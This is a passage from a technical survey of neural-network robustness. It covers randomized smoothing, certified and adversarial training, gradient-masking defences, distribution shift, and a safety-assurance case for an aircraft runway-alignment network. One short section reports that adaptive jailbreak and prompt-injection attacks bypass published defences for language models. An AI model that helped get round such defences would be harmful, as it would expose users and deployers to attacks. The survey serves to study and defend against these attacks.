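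Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures. Newer systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then pass it to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The cleaned picture can differ noticeably from the original, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on noise chosen to confuse it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet from both papers, with clean accuracy in brackets.

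| L2 radius | Noisy training, 2019 | Denoising, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 64% could be off by about nine points either way. They used 10,000 copies of each picture, so with σ = 0.5 they could not certify a radius above 1.6. For larger radii they used σ = 1, which lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 68%.

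Different pictures tolerate different amounts of noise, but choosing σ for each picture is risky, since an attacker who alters the picture might also change σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, and certify that its choice stays the same within some radius of the picture. The overall guarantee covers the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. The extra classifier adds about 60% to the computation.

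In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Using 100 votes took 0.15 seconds but gave no radius, and 12% of the time it gave no answer. Certifying small pictures now takes less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

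Hu and colleagues object that smoothing takes thousands of runs for each picture. They also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes it unsuitable where security is critical. The second objection seems weaker, because when the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

### Training against a bound

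Certified training produces an ordinary network that runs at full speed, and a verifier then proves its robustness one image at a time. The method is usually applied to L-infinity perturbations. The true worst-case loss within a radius is too hard to compute. An attack finds a bad perturbation but perhaps not the worst one, so the loss it causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, and when that bound is low enough, no perturbation within the radius can change the network's answer.

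According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods rely on interval bounds, the simplest bounds that verifiers use. If a layer's inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs have ranges with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| the weights without their signs. For the four-pixel classifier with r = 0.1, the half-width of the cat's lead is 0.6, which matches the worst shift found earlier. During training, the program computes the ranges layer by layer up to the final scores, calculates the loss for the worst combination of scores within them, and uses backpropagation to lower that loss.

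Interval bounds are loose, but training with them currently produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) call this surprising in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. One likely reason is that the network changes during training in a way that tightens the bounds. Interval bounds are loose where large effects cancel, and the network can lower its loss by relying less on such cancellation.

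Another likely reason is that tighter bounds can jump. To bound a ReLU neuron with input z from below, a common method uses the line z if the input's range is mostly positive and the line 0 if it is mostly negative. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range from [−1, 1.01] to [−1.01, 1], the neuron's lower bound jumps from −1 to 0. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps, and interval bounds don't have them.

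Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods also use attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α·(upper bound on the loss) + (1 − α)·(loss under attack).

If the bound is 3, the loss under attack is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. SABR instead computes interval bounds for a smaller box around an adversarial example. Neither method produces a true upper limit on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier run afterwards.

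One CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen trained for verification tests had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at a radius of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues argue that single figures like this make methods hard to compare. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy is neither better nor worse than one with 76% and 64%, and changing a setting such as α can shift a method from one result to the other.

They therefore searched the settings of each method automatically and compared the whole range of trade-offs. They found that many published networks were badly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

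### The methods side by side

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, smoothing has a certified accuracy of 64%, far above LipNeXt's 22.4%. The gap is too large to be due to the small sample, and even the 2019 version of smoothing reached 37%. But smoothing ran a denoiser and a pretrained classifier 10,000 times for each image, while LipNeXt needs only one run.

The results on CIFAR-10 are closer. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certified 81.7% of the pictures, while the smoothed network of Hedayatnia and colleagues classified only 75.2% correctly even without an attack. Smoothing does better at larger radii. It certified 62.8% at 0.5, while LipNeXt certified only 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42).

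Certified training uses a different norm, L-infinity, but one can convert between the two. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values changes by at most 2/255, the L2 length of the change is at most √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. A certificate for an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every such change, so smoothing certifies at least 62.8% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, compared with 66.0% for the network from certified training. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at its largest published radius, which is just under 0.43, so its figure at 0.43 would be slightly lower. The three-point gap between smoothing and certified training is not meaningful, because these networks differ in size and training data and the smoothing result comes from only 500 pictures.

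The conversion becomes wasteful at larger radii. Covering an L-infinity radius of 8/255 would require certifying an L2 radius of about 1.7, and the smoothed network's certified accuracy had already fallen to 46.6% at an L2 radius of 1.

### Do these radii matter in practice?

Many input changes that networks encounter in use are far larger than the certified radii. Adding 10/255 to each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture brightens it so slightly that a person would barely notice, but the change has an L2 length of about 15, five times the largest radius in the smoothing table. Shifting the picture by a few pixels or turning the camera slightly can produce an even larger L2 change. A network could therefore be certified at a radius of 1 on every test image and still fail on pictures taken in fog.

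The protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0% when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. An engineer who expects fog and has no reason to expect attackers would lose accuracy in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't cover fog.

Defenders of certificates can reply that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work, as Cohen and colleagues note, but no future attack can break a correct certificate within its radius. This is a good reason to want certificates against attackers who must keep their changes small, though it does not help against an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign.

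Another reply is that the method extends to other kinds of change. The argument from the Lipschitz constant works for any measure of distance, and Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text that measures distance by counting edits. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to an attacker who changes some of the training labels. Natural changes such as fog, however, would first require a distance that is small for fog and large for changes that alter the right answer.

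Certificates can also cover more complicated tasks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. An attacker has to divide a limited total change in the network's scores among all the pixels. If each pixel's certified radius is 0.01, an attack of length 0.1 can change the labels of at most (0.1/0.01)² = 100 pixels. The certificate assumes the attacker changes the least stable pixels first.

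At a radius of 0.1, this method guaranteed that at least 81.8% of the pixels would stay correct, and it took about 0.1 seconds per picture. Smoothing guaranteed 83.1% but took about a minute. At a radius of 0.17, the gap in accuracy widened, with 77.3% for this method and 84.8% for smoothing.

A valid guarantee can still be too weak to rely on. Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images of the inside of the bowel. For perturbations of radius up to 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. The true worst case may be much better, because the method allows for some changes in the scores that no real perturbation could cause.

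Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so these slope-based methods are hard to apply to language models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the model's answers, and the classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified on ImageNet was a transformer. For a large language model, however, thousands of runs per question would take a lot of computation. Bell-curve noise also can't be added to words, so one would have to delete or replace words at random.

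## Which training methods make models more robust, and by how much?

Most networks that resist attacks in practice have no proof of robustness. Engineers train them on attacked inputs, then measure their robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs they still classify correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Because untried attacks might succeed, this figure can overstate the true accuracy under attack but not understate it. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best robust accuracy is about 75%. A 2020 network from certified training, listed on the public leaderboard RobustBench, has a proven accuracy of only 32% at the same radius.

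### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst perturbed version that an attack can find. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a single gradient step, and Aleksander Madry and co-workers gave the method its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

This has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation, except that δ changes an image x, whose correct label is y, instead of the weights.

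The four-pixel classifier, with weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, illustrates one step of adversarial training. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation changes the picture to (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6) and lowers the cat's lead from 0.5 to −0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss at this attacked picture and moves the weights against it. With a step size of 1, the weights become about 2.26, −0.84, 1.21 and −1.69. The lead on the original picture rises to 0.95, and the worst perturbation still lowers it by 0.6, leaving 0.35. After an ordinary training step with the same step size, the lead under attack would be 0.22.

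In a deep network the worst perturbation is too hard to find exactly. Madry's team approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are ten steps of size α = 2/255, with ε = 8/255. If the attack is too weak, the network may learn to resist it without becoming robust to stronger attacks.

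With the ten extra steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much compute, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Adversarial training can also overfit. Leslie Rice and co-workers found in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls. Huang, Chen and Lin point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy stays stable during this decline. An engineer who watches only those two numbers will therefore miss the problem. Stopping at the peak matched nearly all the gains that researchers had credited to newer versions of adversarial training. On RobustBench, the network from Rice's team scores 53.4%, compared with 44.0% for Madry's, but Rice's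 network is also twice as wide.

### Does robustness need more data?

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers predicted that robustness would take more training data than ordinary accuracy. In their simplest model, one class's examples scatter around a central point and the other class's around the negative of that point.

Suppose that each example has 10,000 measurements, each measurement of the centre is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier could use a single training example as its estimate of the centre, multiply each measurement of a new input by the matching one in the estimate, and add up the products. For new inputs from the same class as the training example, this score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right.

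But the estimate is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of it. Shifting every measurement by 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,000, which reverses the answer. If the classifier averages 25 training examples instead, the noise in its estimate shrinks to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, which is too little to change the answer. Schmidt's team proved that the number of examples needed for robustness in this model grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. This holds for any training method, even when one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

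Researchers soon improved robustness by adding data. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's method | 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Unlabelled photographs added | 2019 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 100 million generated images added | 2021 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
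| 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| 50 million generated images, vision transformer | 2025 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

The networks and training methods also changed from row to row. Wu, Song and colleagues, who trained the transformer in the last row, ran a cleaner test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a smaller version several times, changing only the share of generated images. Increasing that share from zero to 90% raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 56.9% to 73.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. They did not stop training early, so some of the gap is probably due to overfitting that an earlier stop would have prevented.

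These gains fit Schmidt's prediction only loosely. His theorem is about the number of independent examples from the real distribution, but the generator was trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, so it could not add new information about that distribution. The gains more likely came from a steady supply of fresh images, which keeps the network from memorising its training set. The 2019 results with unlabelled photographs support the prediction more directly because those photographs were new data.

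### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers predicted in 2019 that robust networks would have to give up some ordinary accuracy. Suppose one measurement gives the right class 95% of the time and a small perturbation cannot change it. Many other measurements are each only weakly related to the class, but together they give the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse all of these weak signals with small changes, so a robust network has to rely on the first measurement and give up the extra accuracy.

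If the reliable measurement is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable measurement is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

In practice, robust networks lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

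The theorem applies when accuracy depends on signals that an attacker can reverse within the radius, but not when the classes are far enough apart. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and co-workers found that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual radius. Some function could therefore classify all those images accurately and robustly, so much of the observed loss may come from training methods and limited data.

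More recent results support this view. Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, although the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. Wu and colleagues also varied the penalty in TRADES, a common version of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy. Doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1%. It was supposed to raise robust accuracy in exchange, but that also fell, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

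Training on very small perturbations may even improve clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) trained ImageNet networks partly on attacks of radius 0.5/255, which raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. In robotics, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) still found a clear loss of accuracy, though larger models became more accurate under adversarial training. Better methods can recover some of the lost accuracy without enlarging the network. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a 50-layer ImageNet network from 64.0% to 65.5% and made it slightly more robust.

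### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where L is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The other letters are constants, two of which depend on the quality of the images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

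According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. A larger training run then set a record of 73.7%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

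To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. They recognised about 64% of them on average. If they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Partly using GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because the attack had erased the object or turned it into something else. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

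The match between the two figures is suggestive, but both are rough. The formula extrapolates from about 74% to 90%, and the human figure depends on three people who worked on the project. The invalid images are better evidence that a radius of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the right answer, at least for 32×32-pixel images, so no classifier should be expected to score 100%. People and robust networks may also err for different reasons, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that robust ImageNet models do not necessarily sort images as people do.

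Later work has not tested the ceiling. The highest published figure appears to be Wu and colleagues' 75.0%, only 1.3 points above the 2024 record, and it comes from a transformer, a design the formula does not cover. Huang and colleagues further improved robustness at given network sizes by training classifiers to match an image generator's internal representations as well as learn from its images.

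Progress on ImageNet has been faster. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. They saved computation by using small images and one or two attack steps for most of the training, then finishing briefly with larger images and three steps. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as it had for the best earlier network, but it would have taken about 250 times as much without these savings.

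Their experiments also show that using a larger model helps more when the training set is larger too. Moving from a large transformer to a huge one raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points on the standard ImageNet training set and by 2.2 points on a training set about ten times as large.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Suppose an engineer multiplies a network's scores by 100 before the softmax. A lead of 5 for the top class becomes 500, and the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. That is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero and the gradient becomes zero too. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though the perturbations that changed the network's answer before the scaling still change it.

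Defences can hide gradients less obviously, for example by rounding the pixels or making random choices. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In the example above, an adaptive attack would compute the gradient without the multiplication. A defence that stops gradient attacks but fails against random search may be hiding its gradients, since an attacker who can use gradients has more information and should do at least as well as one searching at random.

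Designing an attack for every defence takes time, so RobustBench tests all its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score between 0% and 1.4% on it. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because they need more careful testing and, as Huang and colleagues note, adaptive attacks often break them.

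A fixed test can also overstate robustness. MeanSparse, an addition to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features, appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 record from 73.7% to 75.3%. An adaptive attack cut its score to 73.1%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench lists a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 42.3%, compared with 42.7% for the unmodified network. Wu and colleagues' 75.0% comes from AutoAttack alone, but their network has no added component that might hide gradients, so there is less reason to expect a large drop.

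Inspecting a network's gradients can't replace attacking it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded how the loss and the gradient changed during attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies. The number of attack steps before the first wrong answer distinguished these networks better.

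### Defences for language models

Evaluations of language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in text that a model reads). Stopping a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand a determined attacker.

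Training against attacks can still help on narrow tasks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analysed adversarial training of language models that classify messages as spam. The goal was to cut an attack's success rate to 10% or less with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Larger models reached this goal with less extra computation relative to the amount used in their original training. Models trained against a weaker attack did not reach it at any size, so the training attack has to be strong, as it does for image classifiers.

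Extra computation at inference time may also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take images and text, and found that more computation made them more robust when their training had prepared them to follow security instructions on attacked inputs. Better performance on ordinary data did not by itself improve performance under attack.

### Training for changed data

An engineer who expects fog or a new camera has no attacker to train against, and often does not know how the data will change. The most direct remedy is to vary the training data by randomly distorting the images with noise, colour changes and rotations. The best networks on RobustBench combine such distortions with other methods and score 92.8% on a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, blur and weather, compared with about 73% for an ordinary network. Unlike adversarial training, this does not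 reduce accuracy on clean images, which is above 96% for the leading entries.

Collecting more varied training images can improve robustness more than distorting existing ones. In 2021, Alec Radford and co-workers at OpenAI compared CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored 60.2% and the classifier 25.2%. Alex Fang and co-workers later tested several possible causes and concluded that most of CLIP's advantage came from the diversity of its training images, not from the captions or the training objective.

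More data does not help much if a misleading pattern runs through nearly all of it. In a standard test called Waterbirds, 95% of the water birds in the training set appear in front of water, and most land birds in front of land. A network can do well on average by looking at the background, then fail on a duck in a forest. Shiori Sagawa and co-workers proposed group DRO in 2019, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

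min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in g ].

Training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. A large network can memorise all its training images, which brings every group's training loss close to zero, so reweighting then has little effect. Sagawa's team therefore had to add a strong penalty on large network weights or stop training early.

In a 2021 comparison by Evan Liu and co-workers, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 72.6% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell to 93.5%. The method needs a group label for every training image, which engineers rarely have.

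Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%. So the network had already learned to represent the birds, and most of the error came from how the last layer weighted birds against backgrounds. The method still needs some examples with group labels, and someone has to know about the misleading pattern.

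Averaging weights needs no group labels. When engineers fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, it becomes more accurate there but loses some of its advantage on changed data. Mitchell Wortsman and co-workers found in 2021 that one can keep much of both by mixing the two sets of weights,

θ = (1 − a)·θ(original) + a·θ(fine-tuned),

with a between 0 and 1. Compared with earlier methods, this raised accuracy on five changed versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The mixed network runs as fast as a single one.

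### Gains over a well-tuned baseline

Many other training methods meant to handle data that differs from the training data have done much less well in fair comparisons. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with a range of specialised methods, using the same network, data and tuning effort for each. The models learned from several sources of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classified images from a new source. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point of accuracy on average across seven image collections. Earlier papers had reported larger gains partly because their baselines were badly tuned.

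Weight averaging has held up better. In 2021 Junbum Cha and co-workers averaged the weights from many points in a single training run and beat the previous best method on five of these collections by 1.6 points on average. Badr Youbi Idrissi and co-workers found that discarding images until all the groups were the same size worked about as well as group DRO, so an engineer with group labels should probably try that first.

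### Does one kind of robustness carry over to another?

Robustness carries over best between similar kinds of perturbation. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-weight network only against L-infinity attacks, but it also scored 70.4% against L2 attacks of radius 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained the same way. Against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the pixel changes, it scored only 46.7%.

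Adversarial training makes networks more robust to some natural changes and less robust to others. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that it improved robustness to noise and many kinds of blur but reduced robustness to fog and low contrast. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise and blur disturb, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly found that adversarial fine-tuning helped against changes in structure but not in colour.

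Robustness to artificial changes is also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. In 2020 Rohan Taori and co-workers tested 204 ImageNet models on artificial corruptions and on newly collected photographs and video frames. Models that withstood the corruptions unusually well mostly did no better on the new images than their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set would predict. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several of the natural changes, and those gains were small and uneven.

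## How are these tools used before and after release?

No training method protects a network against every kind of change, so engineers who need a reliable system combine training with tests, proofs and backups. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical example. The study was done at GE for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy.

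The system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilot is incapacitated. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each camera feeds its own neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight computer combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers.

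A failure could destroy the aircraft, so the system falls into level A, the strictest class for aviation software. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures to happen less often than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers need other evidence as well.

### Stating the operating conditions

The work starts with a list of the conditions in which the system has to function, such as lighting, weather and camera position. Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators to agree on this list, because the training data, test data and permitted errors all depend on it.

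The list also shows gaps in the data. All the images for the runway network came from a flight simulator, with one type of aircraft, one runway and a camera on the right wing. Good results on these images would be weak evidence of how well the network works with the nose camera, or on a real runway in the rain.

Engineers can make a list of operating conditions more detailed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method that produced a more detailed list for a collision-avoidance system than earlier descriptions of the same case. But no method lets engineers list a condition that nobody has thought of.

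The engineers then list the changes they expect. Paul and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. Ordinary disturbances missing from the training data, such as noise or a tilted image, may make the network give a wrong position. Changes over time, such as a recalibrated camera, may produce unfamiliar images, which a filter in front of the network should reject. The authors require the training data to include every known variation that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. A system could meet this requirement and still fail under an unknown variation or an attack.

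### Testing by condition and severity

The runway network's creators trained several versions on images from different times of day. The table gives the error of three versions on test images, where lower is better.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

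Paul and colleagues chose the version trained on all four conditions. Its average error over the whole test set is about 6.4, which doesn't show that its error is four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. The version trained only on night images did even worse at night, so the influence of daytime images during training doesn't fully explain the problem.

These figures combine squared errors in position and in angle, so they don't show how far the aircraft would stray from the centre line. A limit for release should be in metres and degrees, and it should cover the largest errors as well as the average.

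Software companies have the same problem with averages. In the practitioner's checklist *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026) warns that a model with 94% accuracy overall may have only 61% on the customers who matter most. Pandey would hold back a release whenever the model gets worse for an important group, even if its average performance does not.

Testing by severity means darkening, blurring or tilting the images in steps and recording where the error first exceeds the limit. In slides on certifying machine learning, Cofer (2023) of the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace also highlights inputs near the boundary of the operating conditions, and compares them to the abnormal inputs that engineers already use to test ordinary flight software. Severity tests measure how much of each change the network tolerates when nothing else changes, so they can miss a failure that a little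 fog and a little glare cause only in combination.

### Worst cases and proofs

Engineers also use attacks designed for the specific system to search for the worst change to an input within a set limit. A successful attack gives them a specific failure to fix, but the system may still be unsafe if every attack fails.

A verifier can go further if the network is small enough. The runway network was designed for use with a verifier called Marabou, so its input images are simplified. Each image is cropped to remove the sky and the aircraft's nose, resized to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divided into 128 squares. Each square is reduced to one number, the average of its 16 brightest pixels, and all the numbers are then shifted so that their average is 0.5. The network's layers have 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, about half as many in total as one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

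An engineer could try to prove, for a given image taken well to the left of the centre line, that no small change makes the network place the aircraft on the right. The proof would cover changes to the 128 numbers, so the engineer has to convert its radius into a limit on changes to the larger image. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the average of the 16 brightest changes by at most ε, and the final shift can add at most another ε. A proof with a radius of 0.02 therefore covers any change of up to 0.01 in every pixel.

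The proof does not cover a small patch of glare. Each square has 256 pixels, but the brightest 16 alone set its value, so sunlight reflected from a puddle could change that value by much more than 0.02. This simplification makes the proof possible, but it may also make the system easier to disturb.

Paul and colleagues would check the network after training and again on the hardware that will run it, because the deployed version may not behave exactly like the trained one. They also keep the data for the final check separate from the development data. Developers who knew the final test images could end up with a network that did well only on those.

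### Release limits and a fallback

Even a network that passes every check will sometimes be wrong. Paul and colleagues accept that it may receive a normal input unlike any in its training data, and that the system usually cannot detect a wrong answer from the output alone. They therefore require the flight computer to announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

If a cycle takes a tenth of a second, the alert comes after one second, by which time an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second has covered 30 metres. A pilot on board could then take over. Paul and colleagues also consider a version with no human supervision, where an alert is not enough because another system has to take over the steering.

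Three networks are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails on one landing in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one landing in a billion. But if one landing in 100,000 is too dark for any of them, all three fail together at least that often. Their outputs might also be wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not trigger an alert.

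Pandey recommends releasing ordinary software gradually. The new model first runs in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but its answers have no effect, and then handles a small share of the work. Engineers can switch back to the old model if results get worse, but they should practise this beforehand, since Pandey has seen a supposedly instant switch take 40 minutes and three approvals. The runway system could run in shadow mode while pilots steer. This would reveal frequent errors under real conditions, but probably not an error that happens once in a million landings.

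### What authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for much the same evidence. In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wants proof that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence depends on the risk. EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

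Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June would extend it to operations that don't require a human to be present, which would include using the runway system without a pilot. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026.

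EASA has also tested whether proofs can serve as evidence for certification. In a project with Collins Aerospace that ended in 2023, it applied formal methods, including the verifiers described earlier, to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The project showed that these methods can help check a network's stability and robustness, but the partners concluded that the tools need to handle larger networks. The example was also a fairly easy case, because maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground, not during a landing. A later project covered harder cases, which EASA lists as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection of aircraft.

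Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series, 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of the available methods and a typical workflow (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its criteria concern four properties: stability (whether the output stays the same when the input changes), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs matter most) and reachability (which states the system can get into). Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, although ISO/IEC members had finished voting on it. The series offers a common method of assessment, but engineers still have to decide how large a change their system should withstand.

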